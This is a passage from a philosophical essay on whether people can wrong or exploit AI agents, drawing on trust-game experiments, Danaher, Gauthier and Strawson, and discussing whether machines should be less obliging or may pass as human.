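The best objection comes from Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*. If a real dog yelps when somebody kicks it, the best explanation is that it feels pain, but if a robot dog does, a better explanation is that its designers made it yelp when kicked. The robot also lacks the nerves and brain that allow a dog to feel pain. Smids sees no reason to ignore this evidence and look only at behaviour.

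In reply to a similar objection, Danaher points out that genetically engineered children would also have designers and would deserve no less consideration. This is true, but Smids claims that knowing how something was designed can explain away its behaviour, not that a designed being cannot matter. People often reason this way, as when they hear a recorded apology for a delayed train and do not conclude that the loudspeaker is sorry. Smids's objection has less force if nobody deliberately built in the behaviour, and Danaher notes that machine learning can produce robots whose purposes their makers did not clearly choose.

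Köhler uses an imaginary creature called a Blockhead to raise a different problem. The Blockhead behaves exactly like a particular human, but only because a chip inside it lists a response to everything that could happen to it. If a boulder were about to crush either the human or the Blockhead, nobody should hesitate to save the human. Danaher can agree, because he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and the Blockhead has nothing that works like a brain. But then what happens inside a robot matters, and people still have to ask what kind of inner workings amount to a mind.

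The AI in the trust game was rather like a tiny Blockhead, since it reproduced human choices without the thinking behind them. Its decision to trust was indistinguishable from a person's, but Danaher asks for consistent behaviour in many situations, and one choice between two options is far too little. So even if ethical behaviourism is correct, it does not show that the second players treated the AI unfairly.

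### Standing that comes from living together

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think it is a mistake to look for hidden properties at all. According to Flattery, they object that philosophers cannot agree which properties give something moral status, or even what "consciousness" means, and that nobody can be certain which beings have these properties. On their relational view, something's moral status depends on how people encounter and respond to it. Gunkel, as quoted by Köhler, writes that another entity is "first and foremost situated in relationship to us".

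Köhler compares this to the theory that things are red because they look red to certain observers in certain conditions. Similarly, a robot would have moral status because certain people, in certain conditions, respond to it with concern. He illustrates this with an experiment on children aged nine to fifteen. Each child spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. They chatted and played a game, and the robot asked for a hug. An adult then ordered it into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. A child could easily feel that this was unfair.

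But a person in another room was controlling Robovie. Köhler argues that people who learn this will stop thinking that the robot deserves moral consideration, even if they still feel sorry for it. If that is right, people's moral concern depends on whether they think something has a mind. Supporters of the relational view could say that a response counts only when people are right about whether the robot has a mind. But they would then have to say which robots have minds, the question they hoped to avoid.

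The relational view also risks making what people owe depend on how much they care. When Karpus and colleagues repeated their games in Japan, people who exploited the AI felt guiltier than Americans who had done the same. If such responses settle the matter, exploiting the same program could be unfair in Tokyo and harmless in New York. That isn't absurd, since customs also differ about what counts as disrespect to the dead, but it is harder to accept that people can reduce their obligations by becoming more callous. Slave owners often showed little concern for the people they enslaved, and this did not reduce what they owed them. To explain why, the relational view needs an account of how people should respond to others, not only how they do.

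### Does a programmed favour deserve a return?

Other theories of fairness begin with cooperation rather than feelings. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that moral rules are terms that self-interested people would rationally accept, because everyone does better when everyone follows them. He concludes that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with others who do the same, and who doesn't cheat them even when they could. The economist Robert Sugden defends a related principle of reciprocity, under which people should do their part in a practice that benefits everyone involved if the others do theirs.

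These theories require both sides to benefit from cooperation, so a program may not qualify even if it cooperates with cooperators, as Gauthier recommends. If an AI trusts a second player who then splits the points equally, each ends up with 70 points instead of 30. The extra 40 points are worth 80 cents to the player and nothing to the AI, so only one side gains unless the AI's money goes to somebody.

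This does not prove that people owe the AI nothing. Gauthier accepted that his theory also leaves out animals and people whose disabilities prevent them from contributing. Most people would reject the idea that they may treat such people as they like, and would conclude that morality includes more than mutual advantage. So something can deserve moral concern even if it can't gain from cooperation.

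Karpus and colleagues suggest that people repay an AI less because it sacrifices nothing, which points to a more specific reason not to return a machine's favour. A person who cooperates has weighed selfish aims against shared ones and could have chosen differently. People see a machine as pursuing the objective its makers gave it, so they see no sacrifice to repay.

Karpus and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of what people do, but it is not very convincing as a justification. Some people are so generous that they help a stranger without any inner conflict, and the stranger still owes them thanks, because they gave up time or money they could have used for something else. The AI in the trust game gave up a guaranteed 30 points, but the points were worthless to it. It sacrificed nothing because it has no interests, not because somebody programmed it. If its earnings go to a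 person, that person bears the risk when the AI trusts, however automatic its choice was.

The games also provide little evidence that people reserve fairness for those who make sacrifices. People repaid human partners less often in the Reciprocity game, where the partner took a risk with nothing to gain, than in the Trust game. However, the people deciding whether to repay also had more to gain by cheating in the Reciprocity game.

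Reciprocity is a better argument against exploiting a machine if one considers the other people who use it. Second players who met a trusting AI earned about 90 points on average, because roughly a third took 70 and the rest took 100. An AI that learned from this would stop trusting people, and later players would get 30 points each. Someone who keeps everything gains 30 points and helps to reduce each later player's earnings by about 60. He is unfair to those players, just as a fisherman who takes more than his share from a lake is unfair to the other fishermen. In LMU Munich's report, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, makes a similar point about traffic. If nobody lets driverless cars in, they will form queues of their own and transport will get no easier.

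This argument applies only to machines that adapt to how people treat them. It also weakens as more people cheat. Under Sugden's principle, people should do their part if others do, and a player who knows that two thirds of the others take everything can fairly say that the others are not doing their part.

### Resentment and guilt

People sometimes get angry with a machine or feel guilty about how they treated it, whether or not they owe it anything. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt "reactive attitudes". People have them because they expect goodwill from one another. A pedestrian resents a cyclist who splashes him on purpose far more than one who did not see the puddle. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an "objective attitude", in which someone treats another person as a problem to manage, as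 a nurse might with a patient who is violent because of a delusion.

Resentment makes sense only towards something that could have shown goodwill and did not. A driverless car has no goodwill to show, so it makes no sense to resent the car for cutting in, though it might make sense to resent the manufacturer if it chose to make the car push in. People seem to draw this distinction to some extent, since participants in *AI-induced indifference* blamed an unfair AI less than an unfair person. Punishing a machine can still make sense without resentment. Someone who rejects an AI's low offer in order to teach it to make better ones takes the objective attitude, much as they would when training a puppy.

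Guilt is harder to assess. A person who feels guilty accepts that somebody has a legitimate complaint against him, but the victim need not be able to make it. A father can rightly feel guilty about neglecting a baby who is too young to resent him, because the baby's interests have suffered and others can complain on its behalf. If a machine has no interests, nobody can complain on its behalf, so guilt towards it is misplaced, like fear of a harmless spider. The guilt is still real and may be hard to get rid of.

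Sweeney reports that Darling treats people's distress at videos of robot "torture" as a sign that they find the conduct morally repugnant. They probably do, but that doesn't make it wrong. Likewise, most Americans felt little guilt about exploiting an AI, but that doesn't show that exploiting it was acceptable. It also matters what the feeling is about. A participant in Japan who felt guilty because he imagined that a person would lose money was not mistaken about machines, although he may have been wrong about where the money went.

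### Should machines be less obliging?

Even if nobody can wrong a machine, designers have to decide how it should respond to people who take advantage of it. Deroy warns that if people realise a robot will cooperate whatever they do, "we will use it to our selfish interest". Karpus and colleagues think policymakers have overlooked this risk. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for beneficial AI, and European guidelines that require AI to be fair. Both concern how machines treat people. If companies and governments advertise that AI is always benevolent, more people may exploit it.

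*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise warns that exploitation may become the norm if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every individual user. In a model it describes, a population that adapts over time interacts with artificial agents whose behaviour is fixed. The population became less cooperative when the agents seemed cooperative enough. One would expect this if the agents never respond to how others treat them, so the result is an argument for machines that do.

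But making a machine less obliging can also harm people. A driverless car could take its turn at a junction instead of waiting for every other driver to go first, which would be fair to its passengers. But it could not credibly threaten to hit somebody who pushed in, and no one should want it to. As long as drivers know it will brake in an emergency, some will take advantage. People, rather than the car, would have to deter them, perhaps with fines based on the car's recordings.

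Companies may also call customers exploitative merely for using what the company offers. If a chatbot's rules entitle a customer to a refund, he is not exploiting the chatbot by asking for one. A reasonable test is whether the company would accept the same conduct towards a human employee with the same instructions. If a firm wants its chatbot to refuse more often than its staff do, it is probably trying to save money rather than to protect fairness.

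Flattery's argument counts against making machines seem more human in the hope that people will be kinder to them. If mistreating robots that seem to feel makes people crueller to one another, the safest course is to build fewer such robots, and he concludes that designers should minimise the appearance of feeling unless they have a good reason not to. A transparent panel showing the robot's circuits would not be enough, because people react to a yelp even when they know that a machine produced it. Flattery also describes a different worry, held by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that treating robots like people diverts care and resources from humans who need them. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five experiments on a related danger, that seeing social and emotional abilities in AI may make people more willing to mistreat human workers.

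### May a machine pass as a person?

Hiding that a partner is a machine can make people cooperate more, and Karpus and colleagues ask whether doing so could ever be legitimate. The strongest case for this deception is a repeated game in which both sides gain from cooperation. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people who cooperated more with the program also tended to earn more, so someone who believed it was human might have earned more as a result. Lying to patients for their own good can be justified in a similar way, but most people no longer accept that justification from doctors.

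A one-shot game lacks even that excuse. A second player who splits the points with an AI because he thinks it is a person loses 60 cents. If the mindless-machine argument is sound and nobody else receives the AI's earnings, he was entitled to keep that money, and the designers tricked him out of it. If a person receives the earnings, the player may have had a good reason to share, but the designers could have told him about that person instead of lying.

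Concealment could also harm people who have nothing to do with the machine. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who are unsure whether a partner is human may start to exploit humans too. Suppose that, as in the trust game, players split the points with 75 per cent of the people and 34 per cent of the AI agents who trust them. If they learned that half of all supposedly human partners were machines, they might split the points with only about 55 per cent of these partners, so fewer real people would get a fair share. This assumes that players average the two rates, which Dvorak and colleagues' players did not seem to do, though in their games a person received the money either way.

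People share more with a machine that earns money for a person, so designers can often appeal to fairness without disguising anything. An empty driverless car, for example, could display that it is on its way to collect a passenger, if that is true.
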